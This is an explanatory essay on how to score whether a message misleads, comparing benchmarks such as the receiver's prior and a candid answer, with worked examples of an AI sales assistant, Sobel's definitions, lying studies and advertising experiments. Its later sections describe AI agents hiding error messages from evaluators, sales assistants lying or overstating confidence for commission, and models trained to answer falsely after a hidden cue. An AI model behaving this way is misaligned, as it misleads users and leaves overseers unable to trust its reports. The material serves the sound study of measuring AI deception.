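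## The beliefs a candid answer would have produced

A buyer may have no mechanic to call and no time to search, but the assistant can always answer differently. The remaining benchmark is therefore the belief that a candid answer from the same sender would have produced.

The belief a candid answer would have produced differs most clearly from the prior when the sender discloses only part of what it knows. Suppose a dealer's assistant earns commission on new batteries. It has read a good file correctly, and its credence that the old battery will last three more years is 0.9. The battery does last that long. When the buyer asks, the assistant says only that the car started this morning, which raises the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.6. A candid answer would have raised this trusting buyer's credence to 0.9.

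| Target | Compared with the prior (0.5) | Compared with a candid answer (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (1) | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Sender's credence (0.9) | −0.07 | +0.09 |

The sign of the result here depends on the comparison point, and the target affects only its size. A candid answer would have reduced the buyer's squared error, measured against the truth, by 0.24. The assistant's remark reduced it by 0.09, leaving 0.15 that a candid answer would have removed.

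### Sobel's definition

Sobel compares a message with every other message the sender could have sent, candid or not. Write µ(· | *m*) for the receiver's probabilities after message *m*. For a sender who knows the true state, *m* is deceptive if there is an alternative message *n* such that

µ(· | *m*) = *p* µ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) *ρ*

Here *p* is at least 0 but less than 1, and *ρ* is a distribution that gives the true state no probability at all. The receiver's actual beliefs are then a blend of beliefs they could have had and beliefs that rule out the truth. (The alternative must leave the true state some probability, so a sender does not deceive a receiver whom no message could persuade to consider the truth.)

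Suppose the battery will fail this winter, but the buyer thinks it could fail this winter, fail next winter or last. One available answer, *n*, would leave the buyer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively. Blending these equally with certainty that the battery will last gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so an answer *m* that produces those beliefs is deceptive. Sobel also gives an equivalent test, which divides each state's probability after *m* by its probability after *n* and checks that no state has a lower ratio than the true one. Here the ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so *m* meets the test.

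A message is strongly deceptive if an alternative would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth, shrinking the probability of every false state by the same factor *p*:

µ(· | *n*) = *p* µ(· | *m*) + (1 − *p*) *I*

where *I* is certainty of the true state. From 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, going halfway to the truth gives 0.65, 0.05 and 0.3. With three or more states, beliefs seldom line up like this, so strong deception is unusual. With only two states, the two definitions agree. They also agree if the sender could have told the whole truth and been believed, because any message that leaves the receiver in doubt is then strongly deceptive.

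Strong deception always raises the squared error, because the alternative's error is *p*² times the message's. In the example, the alternative's error would have been 0.22, compared with 0.86 for the message. Under the weaker definition, a deceptive message can lower the squared error. If the alternative would have left the buyer at 0.1, 0.9 and 0, a message that leaves the buyer at 0.09, 0.81 and 0.1 is deceptive, but its squared error is lower (1.49 against 1.62) because it also reduces the buyer's confidence in a false state that the buyer would have been nearly sure of.

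Sobel gives two reasons for not using the prior. The first is that a message could count as deceptive even though it has no influence on the receiver. For example, a buyer who distrusts dealers might lower their probability that the battery lasts from 0.5 to 0.4 as soon as a dealer's assistant speaks, whatever it says. If the battery does last, every possible message scores +0.11 against the prior, although the choice of message made no difference. The second reason is that a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. Suppose the buyer drops to 0.4 on hearing reassurance and to 0.3 on hearing a hedged answer. Both answers count as misleading against the prior, but against the best available message, reassurance scores zero and the hedge scores +0.13. Sobel notes that a sender can be in this position only if the receiver is out of equilibrium. If receivers update correctly, their posteriors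 average out to the prior, so at least one message must leave the true state no less probable than before.

These are good reasons not to use the prior as the benchmark for blaming a sender, but weaker reasons to ignore it altogether. The buyer whose belief dropped to 0.4 is worse informed than before the conversation, and anyone assessing whether dealers' assistants do more harm than good should count that loss, whoever is at fault.

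Sobel gives partial disclosure as the practical case where the two standards differ. Partial disclosure improves on the prior, but he counts it as deceptive when the sender could have disclosed everything. He proposes a separate word, "persuasive", for a message that leads the receiver to act differently than they would have on their prior alone. Whether a message is deceptive also depends on what else the sender could have said. By his definition, the predatory firefly at equilibrium does not deceive by flashing, because its only alternative, staying dark, would convince the male that no predator was there.

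### Worse beliefs for which decision?

*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel's slides for a later talk (2023), gives several definitions of "further from the truth" and matches each to a class of decisions. Under each definition, one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it is more damaging for receivers who face that kind of decision. Strong deception is matched to all possible preferences, so a strongly deceptive message never helps a receiver who acts sensibly on their beliefs. The weaker definition is matched to decisions that have one correct action for each state, such as which product to buy. The definition that compares only the probability receivers assign to the true state is matched to a class of logarithmic payoffs.

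If the receiver is deciding only whether to buy, only the total probability of the states in which buying would be right matters. Suppose again that the battery will fail this winter, and that the buyer should take the car only if the battery will last. The first answer leaves the buyer with a probability of 0.5 that the battery fails this winter, 0.1 that it fails next winter and 0.4 that it lasts. The second leaves them with 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The second is much worse by squared error (1.34 against 0.42), and it is also the deceptive one under Sobel's earlier definition. But a buyer who takes the car whenever the chance of the battery lasting exceeds 0.3 would buy it after the first answer and not after the second. The second answer would do more harm to someone who already owns the car and is deciding when to replace the battery.

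Sobel concludes that the proper definition depends on what one knows about the receiver's preferences, and calls strong deception the conservative choice. The choice of definition matters mainly when a message bears on several possibilities, because a total squared error may then include mistakes that don't affect the receiver's decision.

### Does withholding mislead?

The commission-earning assistant left the buyer better informed than before, and many people would hesitate to call that misleading. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that someone can deceive a person by causing them to lose a true belief or preventing them from gaining one. They called this negative deception, and used positive deception for adding or sustaining a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of hiding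 part of a newspaper so that someone does not learn of a distant earthquake. Chisholm and Feehan also count omissions, such as letting someone remain without a true belief that one could have given them.

Mahon and Carson reply that hiding the truth keeps people in the dark but does not deceive them. They hold that deception must produce a mistaken belief, such as that Riga is the capital of Estonia, and that merely not knowing the capital is ignorance. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. On Mahon and Carson's view, the assistant has not deceived a buyer left at 0.6 when the battery will last, because the buyer has acquired no false belief.

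But this narrower view does not support using the prior as the comparison point either. Mahon and Carson both accept that you can deceive someone by causing them to keep a false belief. Suppose the buyer's credence that the battery will last is 0.8, the battery will soon fail, and the buyer is about to read a service record that would lower their credence to 0.2. If the assistant talks them out of reading it, their credence stays at 0.8. The conversation scores zero against the prior and +0.60 against the credence the buyer would have had without the conversation.

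The line between ignorance and error is also harder to draw for degrees of belief. Fallis (2020), in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, defines keeping someone in the dark as intentionally causing them not to have a true belief, and extends the definition to credences. But a credence of 0.6 in a true claim differs only in degree from a credence of 0.4. We can still distinguish a message that lowered the receiver's credence in the truth below the prior from one that raised it, but by less than a candid answer would have. The two camps can therefore agree on both numbers, −0.09 and +0.15, and disagree only about which one to call "misleading".

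Calling every shortfall misleading would be a problem, because people also withhold things for good reasons. Mahon observes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. If a customer asks an assistant for another customer's address, a refusal leaves the customer much further from the truth than a candid answer would, yet refusing is right. One remedy is to exclude from the benchmark any disclosure the sender had a duty not to make, and to compare the message with an open refusal instead.

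Scoring only the battery claim misses another difference between an open refusal and a half-truth. A buyer who hears "I can't discuss the file" knows that there is more to learn, whereas one who asks about the next three years and hears that the car started this morning may conclude that the file contains nothing else of importance. We can score that conclusion too. If the remark raises the buyer's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9, the remark scores +0.56 against the prior, because the file in fact contains a great deal more. Partial disclosure can therefore mislead by the stricter standard too, provided that we also score the receiver's resulting belief about how complete the answer is.

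### Which alternatives count

Everything so far assumes that we know what the sender should have said instead. For the commission-earning assistant, at least three answers are possible. It could have told the whole truth by handing over the forty-page file. It could have given the best answer of about the same length as its actual one, such as "probably, about nine chances in ten". Or we could ask what the most accurate belief is that any message at all could have induced. Suppose the buyer can make little of the file and would reach only 0.7 from reading it, but believes whatever the assistant states outright. The remark that left the buyer at 0.6 then scores as follows:

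| Alternative | Resulting credence | Score, measured from the truth | Score, measured from the sender's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 0.7 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Best honest answer of equal length | 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Most accurate belief, judged by the truth | 1.0 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Most accurate belief, judged by the sender's credence | 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Telling the whole truth is the easiest standard to meet here, because a receiver can learn less from a long document than from one good sentence. The receiver's belief would be closest to the truth if the assistant said the battery will certainly last, but the assistant does not believe that. Using an honest answer of equal length as the benchmark avoids both problems.

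Regulators face the same choice. In his slides, Sobel lists the alternatives open to companies that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission or private plaintiffs accused of deception. Volkswagen, which advertised its diesel cars as environmentally safe while hiding the devices it used to cheat emissions tests, could have told the truth or said nothing. Kellogg's advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than those who skipped breakfast, although half of the children in its study showed no increase. The company could have described the evidence in full or talked about other features of the cereal.

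A sceptical parent might give only a 0.1 probability that the cereal would make their child more attentive before seeing the advertisement, and 0.8 afterwards. The study suggests a target of about 0.5. The attentiveness claim scores −0.07 compared with an advertisement about the taste, which would have left the parent at 0.1. It scores +0.09 compared with a full description of the evidence, which would have brought the parent to 0.5. Anyone who says the company should have sent "another message" therefore needs to specify which one, because the choice can change the sign of the score.

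### A receiver who discounts what they hear

The candid answer and the most effective answer also differ when the receiver is distrustful. Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.8, and a buyer who starts at 0.5 moves only halfway to whatever the assistant claims. If the assistant says 0.8, the buyer ends at 0.65, but if it claims to be certain, the buyer ends at 0.75, closer to the assistant's own credence.

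If the target is the assistant's credence and the comparison point is the best available message, the candid answer scores +0.02 and the exaggeration scores zero. An assistant that said exactly what it thought would then count as misleading because it didn't exaggerate. If the comparison point is the candid answer instead, that answer scores zero by definition and the exaggeration scores −0.02. Candour then no longer counts as misleading, but the exaggeration still counts as helpful.

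The conflict arises with this buyer only if the sender is unsure of the true state. A sender who is certain, as in Sobel's basic model, cannot exaggerate, because the candid claim is already the strongest one possible.

The exaggeration looks worse if other people hear it too. A trusting buyer who hears that the battery will certainly last ends with a belief of 1.0 instead of 0.8, which scores +0.04 relative to candour. If half of the buyers are trusting and half are distrustful, the average is +0.01, so the exaggeration misleads on balance. Distrustful buyers may also notice the habit and discount later claims more heavily. But if all the buyers are distrustful, the exaggeration still scores better than candour, so a rule about sincerity is needed here too.

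Distrust also makes it harder to work out what people would have believed after a candid message, and senders are not reliable judges of this. In three experiments, *Why Don't People Lie More* found that senders often overestimate how believable true messages are relative to false ones. If an auditor relied on senders' estimates, the benchmark would tend to be too close to the truth, making their actual messages look more misleading than they were. An auditor can avoid that error by measuring the beliefs of people who receive a candid version.

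### Advertisements and their corrected versions

Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) ran such a test in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*. They took ten magazine advertisements, each with a claim that conflicted with the facts, and wrote a corrected version of each. They recruited 99 members of parents', church and women's organizations around Chicago, and kept the 82 who had little trouble reading the material. For each product, some people saw the original advertisement, some saw the corrected one, and some answered the questions without seeing either.

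Russo and colleagues counted only false beliefs that would help sell the product. One advertisement said a banana has 85 calories, when the average is 101, so they counted the belief that a banana has fewer than 100 calories but not the belief that it has 120. They reasoned that advertisers have every incentive to correct mistakes that would hurt sales themselves.

If we score each person as simply right or wrong, the share who were wrong is also the average squared error, and subtracting one share from another gives a score for the original advertisement. These are the six products for which Russo and colleagues found a significant difference between the original and the correction:

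| Product | Wrong without any advertisement | Wrong after the original | Wrong after the correction | Score against no advertisement | Score against the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | 44% | 92% | 20% | +0.48 | +0.72 |
| Chevrolet Nova | 0% | 65% | 16% | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Carlton cigarettes | 94% | 92% | 40% | −0.02 | +0.52 |
| Diet Imperial margarine | 85% | 100% | 24% | +0.15 | +0.76 |
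| Granola bars | 87% | 82% | 56% | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| Tang breakfast drink | 39% | 40% | 12% | +0.01 | +0.28 |

Only the first two advertisements significantly increased false beliefs compared with no advertisement. Russo and colleagues call the other four "exploitively" misleading because they take advantage of a mistake people already make. Carlton, for example, truthfully said that its cigarettes had the least tar, but compared them with a list of rivals that left out the closest ones. Almost everyone believed that the next-lowest brand had more than 1 mg of tar, whether or not they had seen the list.

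Russo and colleagues report all six differences from the correction as significant at the 5% level, but the published proportions give two-sided p-values of about 0.10 for the granola bars and 0.05 for Tang. The differences for the other four products are too large to attribute to chance.

The meaning of a difference between the original and corrected advertisements depends on how the correction works. Russo and colleagues require the correction to leave the advertisement's legitimate selling points intact, and on average it did. After seeing either version, 73% of people gave the right answer about a true claim, compared with 44% of those who saw no advertisement. Other researchers had proposed comparing advertisements with a bare product description, which would have removed the persuasion as well.

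A correction can delete the misleading part of a message or replace it with information. The revised Carlton list gave the tar content of the closest rival, and the revised margarine advertisement warned against using the product for baking. People who read the revised versions were more often right, as expected, because they had just read the answer. These two results show how much readers could have learned from the originals, but not that the originals exploited their mistake, since adding the same facts to a harmless advertisement would probably have had a similar effect. For the granola bars, Russo and colleagues only deleted the word "wholesome", which is a better test of exploitation but has the weakest statistical support.

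Advertisers might object that the comparison forces them to educate the public. Russo and colleagues answer that regulators often have good reason to require information, such as a warning on a drug, and that how much they should require depends on the harm. This is the same dispute over withholding, and an experiment can't settle it because it can show how many false beliefs a correction would remove, but not whether the advertiser had a duty to remove them.

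Sometimes a false belief cannot be reduced without weakening a true one. Russo and colleagues imagine a new painkiller that relieves every common pain except one. The better an advertisement conveys how powerful the drug is, the more people will wrongly assume that it also works for the exception, even if the advertisement says otherwise. Russo and colleagues do not apply their test to such cases and leave regulators to weigh the effects on both beliefs.

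### Hidden errors and a reference policy

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison for AI agents trained with human feedback, where the evaluator sees only part of what the agent does. In one example, an agent installs software and can divert error messages away from the log that the evaluator reads. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, training rewards the agent for hiding failures.

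For each course of events, let *G* be its true value to the evaluator and *G*_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the log. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*)

underestimation = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs)

They then average each error over all the outcomes that could follow from an agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation is higher and it looks better to the evaluator. In their main result, the reference is the policy that is actually best for the evaluator.

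Training on such feedback can go wrong in only two ways. Suppose it produces a policy that looks as good as possible but isn't the best, while the best policy doesn't look as good. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower. Lang and colleagues call the second failure "overjustification", which means sacrificing real value to make a good impression. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

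Overjustification shows why the most accurate belief is a poor standard to apply to every answer. Lang and colleagues give the analogy of a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Describing it for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed about that work, but it would be a worse use of the meeting.

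The truly best policy differs from a candid answer because it changes what the agent does as well as what the evaluator sees, and it can also leave the evaluator with too high an opinion of the outcome. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and the evaluator values it at 12. Another agent does work worth 6 but hides some errors, and the evaluator values it at 8. Both are overestimated by 2, so the second agent shows no deceptive inflation relative to the best policy. If the second agent had done the same work and left the errors in the log, the evaluator would have valued it at 6. Compared with that version, the overestimate is 2 instead of zero, so the agent does show deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues' definition allows any reference policy, so an auditor could use the same agent with an honest log.

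## When the AI is mistaken or unsure

A candid sender passes on its mistakes along with its knowledge, and an insincere answer can turn out to be true. The benchmarks differ most in these cases. Suppose a buyer asks a dealer's AI assistant whether a used car has a new timing belt, a part that can ruin the engine if it snaps. The buyer initially thinks the probability is 0.5, and the assistant has the car's service file.

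The assistant might make an honest mistake. It thinks an invoice for another car's belt is for this car's, reaches a credence of 0.9 that the belt is new, and tells the buyer so. The buyer trusts it and also moves to 0.9. But the belt is the original, and the file, read properly, supports a credence of only 0.2.

The assistant might also tell the truth by accident. This time the file contains a genuine invoice, which supports a credence of 0.8 that the belt is new, but the assistant thinks the invoice belongs to another car, so its credence is only 0.1. It tells the buyer the belt is new to get the sale. The buyer's credence rises to 0.9, and the belt is new.

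The assistant might also overstate its confidence. Suppose again that the belt is new, but the file contains only an undated note about it, which supports a probability of 0.6 that it is new. The assistant reads the note correctly but tells the buyer flatly that the belt is new, and the buyer's probability moves to 0.95.

If a candid answer would always have brought the buyer to the assistant's own credence, the scores are as follows:

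| Case | Comparison point | Truth | Sender's credence | Full-information posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Prior (0.5) | +0.56 | −0.16 | +0.40 |
| Honest mistake | Candid answer (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidental truth | Prior (0.5) | −0.24 | +0.48 | −0.08 |
| Accidental truth | Candid answer (0.1) | −0.80 | +0.64 | −0.48 |
| Overstated confidence | Prior (0.5) | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
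| Overstated confidence | Candid answer (0.6) | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

The honest mistake moved the buyer's belief away from both the truth and what the file supports, so it scores as misleading on either target when compared with the buyer's prior. If the target is instead the assistant's credence, the same comparison scores it as helpful, because the buyer ended up believing exactly what the assistant believed. Compared with a candid answer, the mistake scores zero on every target, because the assistant's answer was candid. This benchmark therefore never counts a sincere error as misleading, however careless the sender was and however much the error harms the buyer.

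A comparison with a candid answer still needs a target, even though the target makes no difference to that zero. Against a candid answer, the accidental truth scores −0.80 when the target is the truth. It gets a positive score, +0.64, only when the target is the assistant's own credence. A candid answer would have left the buyer at 0.1, nearly certain of something false, so the insincere answer helped the buyer greatly if we measure from the truth. The most favourable score in the table therefore goes to an assistant that tried to mislead by saying the opposite of what it believed.

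Judging many sales together may not reveal the habit either. Suppose the assistant says the belt is new whenever its credence in that is 0.1. Among cars where that credence is sound, one belt in ten is new, and its answers average +0.48 against the prior, measured from the truth. Among cars whose invoices it has misattributed, eight belts in ten are new, and the average is −0.08. If more than six in seven of its low credences come from misattributed invoices, the overall average is negative, so the assistant looks helpful even though it misleads nine out of ten buyers of the cars whose files it read correctly.

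The choice of target affects the overstated answer's score only because the belt happened not to be the original. The assistant read the file correctly, so its credence and the full-information posterior are both 0.6. With the truth as the target, the answer scores −0.25 against the prior, but it would have scored +0.65 if the belt had been the original. The comparison point matters less here than it would for a milder overstatement. With 0.6 as the target, an answer that brought the buyer to 0.7 would score zero against the prior, because 0.7 is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. Comparison with a candid answer would count any overshoot as misleading.

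No target gives a positive score in all three cases. The truth gives one only for the honest mistake. The sender's credence gives one only for the two insincere answers, the overstatement and the accidental truth. The full-information posterior gives one for the honest mistake and the overstatement. This isn't necessarily a defect. The accidental truth left the buyer better informed, so a measure of harm should not count it, but the developer would still want to know about it.

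### Two numbers instead of one

One proposal is to report two numbers. The first is how much the receiver's error changed from before the message to after it, measured from the truth or the full-information posterior. The second is how far the sender departed from candour, measured from its own credence and compared with what a candid answer would have produced. Krauss similarly distinguishes the damage a speaker does from the damage it expects to do. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a precedent in tests of language models, since it measures lying and accuracy separately.

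Two further cases help to test the proposal. In the ordinary lie, the belt is old and the file supports a probability of 0.1 that it is new. The assistant knows this but still convinces the buyer that the probability is 0.9. In the unlucky answer, the file soundly supports 0.9 and the assistant says so, but the belt is the original one.

| Case | Receiver's error, from the truth | Receiver's error, from the full-information posterior | Departure from candour |
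|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | +0.56 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Accidental truth | −0.24 | −0.08 | +0.64 |
| Overstated confidence | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Ordinary lie | +0.56 | +0.48 | +0.64 |
| Unlucky answer | +0.56 | −0.16 | 0 |

Two numbers are enough to distinguish the honest mistake from the lie. Whether they also distinguish the honest mistake from the unlucky answer depends on the target for the receiver's error. When the target is the truth, both cases score +0.56 and 0, although only one assistant needs fixing. When the target is the full-information posterior, the honest mistake scores +0.40 and the unlucky answer −0.16. This is a good reason to prefer the full-information posterior where someone can estimate it, and to report the truth-based figure as an average over many answers where nobody can.

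Each number also reveals a problem that the other can miss. An assistant that avoids opening the file can keep its departure from candour low, but the buyer's error, measured from what the file supports, still rises. The medical AI that is 0.95 sure a patient is healthy but repeats the doctors' 0.6 looks harmless when measured from the doctors' figure, but its departure from candour is +0.12, which would show a developer that it is telling the judges what they already think.

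Adding the two numbers would lose much of this. When the receiver's error is measured against the truth, the honest mistake totals +0.56 and the accidental truth +0.40, so the sincere assistant looks worse. If candour counts double, the totals become +0.56 and +1.04, and the order reverses. The measurements cannot settle the weights, which depend on how much one cares about the buyer's loss now compared with the risk of keeping a dishonest assistant.

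The proposal has more trouble with a sender that has no settled view. *The MASK Benchmark* asks a model a neutral question three times, adds two prompts about related details, and treats the model as holding a belief only if all the answers are consistent. If they aren't, it doesn't count the model as having lied. This is reasonable for lying, but it lets a model bluff about anything on which its answers vary. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which proposes a logical model for checking statements against both the speaker's beliefs and the world, has the opposite problem. It assumes the speaker thinks a statement is false whenever the speaker's beliefs don't support it, so it cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its negation. As a result, it classifies an unsure speaker's flat assertion as dishonest.

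Using degrees of belief avoids this all-or-nothing choice. If the assistant's credence is 0.5 and its flat answer brings the buyer's credence to 0.95, its departure from candour is +0.20. If the buyer still ends at 0.95, the departure is +0.12 when the assistant's credence is 0.6, and below 0.01 when it is 0.9. However, the assistant's credence is difficult to establish.

### What people call a lie

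People's use of the word "lie" depends more on candour than on accuracy. Coleman and Kay had people rate eight stories from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). Two of the stories closely match the honest mistake and the accidental truth. In one, a nurse mixes up two charts and tells a doctor the wrong operation for a patient. In the other, a girl who hasn't studied for a test tells her mother she is sick, and to her surprise she really is.

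According to Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, the nurse's average was between 1.94 and 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian respondents, while the girl's was between 4.67 and 5.95 in earlier studies. Actual falsity was the weakest predictor of a lie in Coleman and Kay's experiment, as Kneer (2021) notes in *Can a Robot Lie?*

Turri and Turri challenged this conclusion in *The Truth about Lying* (2015). In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. When Jacob honestly named the brother's house, only 8% of participants judged that he had lied or had not told the truth. When he tried to mislead the agents by naming the grocery store and was accidentally right, 78% did.

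Turri and Turri suspected that people were taking Jacob's perspective or expressing disapproval, so they gave new participants more options. When Jacob's statement was accidentally true, 88% said he "tried to tell a lie but failed", and only 2 of 41 said he had succeeded. In a third experiment, people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", and 10% said he had lied. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie must be false.

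Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann objected in 2016 that these options are unnatural for anyone who thinks disbelief is enough for a lie. On that view, a person who tries to lie by saying something they disbelieve has already lied, so someone who holds it may read "failed" as meaning that the statement turned out to be true. The choice between lying and only thinking one has lied has the same flaw. Kneer reports that most findings for English-speaking adults support the view that a lie can be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dictionary definition too narrow because it requires falsity.

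Turri and Turri's four options are useful for measuring how far a message misleads, regardless of who is right about what "lie" means. When Jacob made an honest error, 88% of participants said that he tried to tell the truth but failed. When intention and outcome matched, 95% chose the corresponding option. So people can judge the attempt and the outcome separately if the question allows it, and they mostly agree on both. The two-number proposal also separates the attempt from the outcome.

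Kneer tested whether people judge an AI speaker differently from a human one. His 333 participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an AI-driven robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In half of the versions, she has just gone out without Ken knowing.

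When Ken's statement was false, 92% of participants said he had lied, whether he was human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kneer also asked whether Ken had actually deceived the guest. Nearly everyone said yes when the statement was false, but fewer than 20% did when it was true. Most participants thus judged "lie" by what Ken believed and "deceive" by what happened to the guest's beliefs. A single score could not match both judgments when a statement is accidentally true.

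Adha found the reverse of the usual order in 102 Indonesian responses to translations of the eight stories. The nurse's honest mistake averaged 4.59 and the girl's accidental truth 3.27. Adha concludes that factual falsity matters most to Indonesian speakers. But both averages are fairly close to 4, the score for "can't say", and the respondents' comments suggest that some did not see the nurse's mistake as honest. One wrote that the nurse had lied because she pretended to know the answer, which is an objection to overstated confidence that the story was not meant to include.

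These experiments are all more about lying than misleading, though Kneer's question about actual deception comes closest to measuring an effect on beliefs. The experiments show that many people regard a failed attempt to mislead as a fault, even when the speaker is a machine, but they can't show that departure from candour is the right measure of misleading.

AI users also encounter errors that involve no attempt to mislead. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* treats any false, inaccurate or misleading output from ChatGPT as a "banal" form of deception. The 220 people it surveyed most often reported oversimplifications and outdated information. Outdated information given sincerely is an honest mistake, so an auditor who measured only candour would miss one of the problems these users reported most often.

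Researchers who test AI models for deception must choose between these views when they write instructions for their judges. *Did you lie?* (2026) tells an AI judge that a false statement the assistant believes is not a lie, and that a true one can be a lie if the assistant thought it was false. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) also excludes ordinary errors, but its AI monitor clears any answer that agrees with the correct one unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. The assistant that told the truth about the belt by accident would count as lying under the first paper's rubric, but the second paper's monitor might clear it if the assistant's reasoning did not reveal its aim.

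### How sure users think the AI is

The speakers in these stories are rarely unsure, but AI assistants often are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's wording conveys its uncertainty. They had GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o answer questions and explain their answers, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. The 301 participants, all in the United States, saw the explanation but not this probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

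People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In a hypothetical example from Steyvers and colleagues, a model's confidence in its answer is 0.46 and a reader's is 0.95. If a candid answer would have brought the reader to 0.46, the departure from candour is +0.24, twice that of the overstated answer about the belt.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overtrust a model in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants could not know that the questions were unusually hard for the models. These models are also several generations old, and newer ones may hedge more.

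Readers' difficulty in telling correct answers from incorrect ones is harder to explain away. Steyvers and colleagues took pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculated how often the correct one got the higher confidence. The rate was 75–78% for the models' own probabilities but only 59–60% for readers, where guessing would give 50%. A general warning could correct readers who merely trusted every answer a little too much, but it can't help them tell which answers to doubt, because the models' default explanations barely indicate which ones those are.

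In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A long explanation can therefore offset the effect of a model sincerely saying that it is unsure.

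The departure from candour depends on what counts as a candid answer. Suppose the assistant, with a credence of 0.6 that the belt is new, says it is "somewhat sure", adds a long explanation, and leaves the buyer at 0.8. A sender that aimed to convey how sure it is would choose an answer that people take to mean about 0.6. By that standard, the departure is +0.04. It would be zero if any sincere hedge counted as candid, but the stricter standard fits the definition of a candid answer better. The departure of +0.04 is still much less than the +0.12 for the flat statement, and a developer could reduce it further by shortening the explanation.

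Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the benefit of matching the wording to the model's confidence, using responses from their second experiment in which the two happened to match. For these responses, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and learning that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. It can still prompt someone to check, as when a buyer who hears that the belt is only probably new asks a mechanic to look.

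To apply this to many answers, an auditor needs to know how confident each one sounds to people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) criticises an earlier method that researchers had checked against only 18 phrases, and provides a large set of hedged statements with people's ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a group of language models estimate such ratings, and their estimates correlate with people's ratings at about 0.85.

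That correlation is high enough for ranking answers by how sure they sound, but the scores also depend on the level of the estimates. If the models' estimates were all 0.1 too high, the correlation would stay the same, but the overstated answer's departure from candour would rise from +0.12 to +0.20, because the estimate would put the buyer at 1.05 instead of 0.95. The auditor would probably notice that error, since a credence can't exceed 1. For an answer that leaves the buyer at 0.8, the same error would raise the score from +0.04 to +0.09 without any such warning.

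Confident delivery can also make people follow false answers. Asad and colleagues asked three open-weight models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. For deceptive answers, the models often rated their ability to defend the answer higher than its chance of being correct. People compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would sooner follow the answer the model had rated as easier to defend.

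The models' low ratings for correctness were a good sign of deception. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ratings separated deceptive answers from others with a score of up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for a false answer, and up to 0.89 when they didn't. A model that gives an answer it rates as probably wrong isn't being candid, and its ratings can reveal this. They can't reveal an honest mistake in the same way, because a mistaken model rates its wrong answer highly. The ratings also failed to detect deception in some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden cue, because those models rated their false answers highly too.

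For ordinary questions, a model's stated confidence is a less reliable guide. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) set six frontier models a single task about guessing authors' ages, and found that five models' stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether they were right. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high figure depended more on which model had answered than on whether the answer was right. Results were more favourable in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where two of 15 models stated their confidence on 200 questions more accurately than the human tester, as measured by squared error. Several models, however, did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

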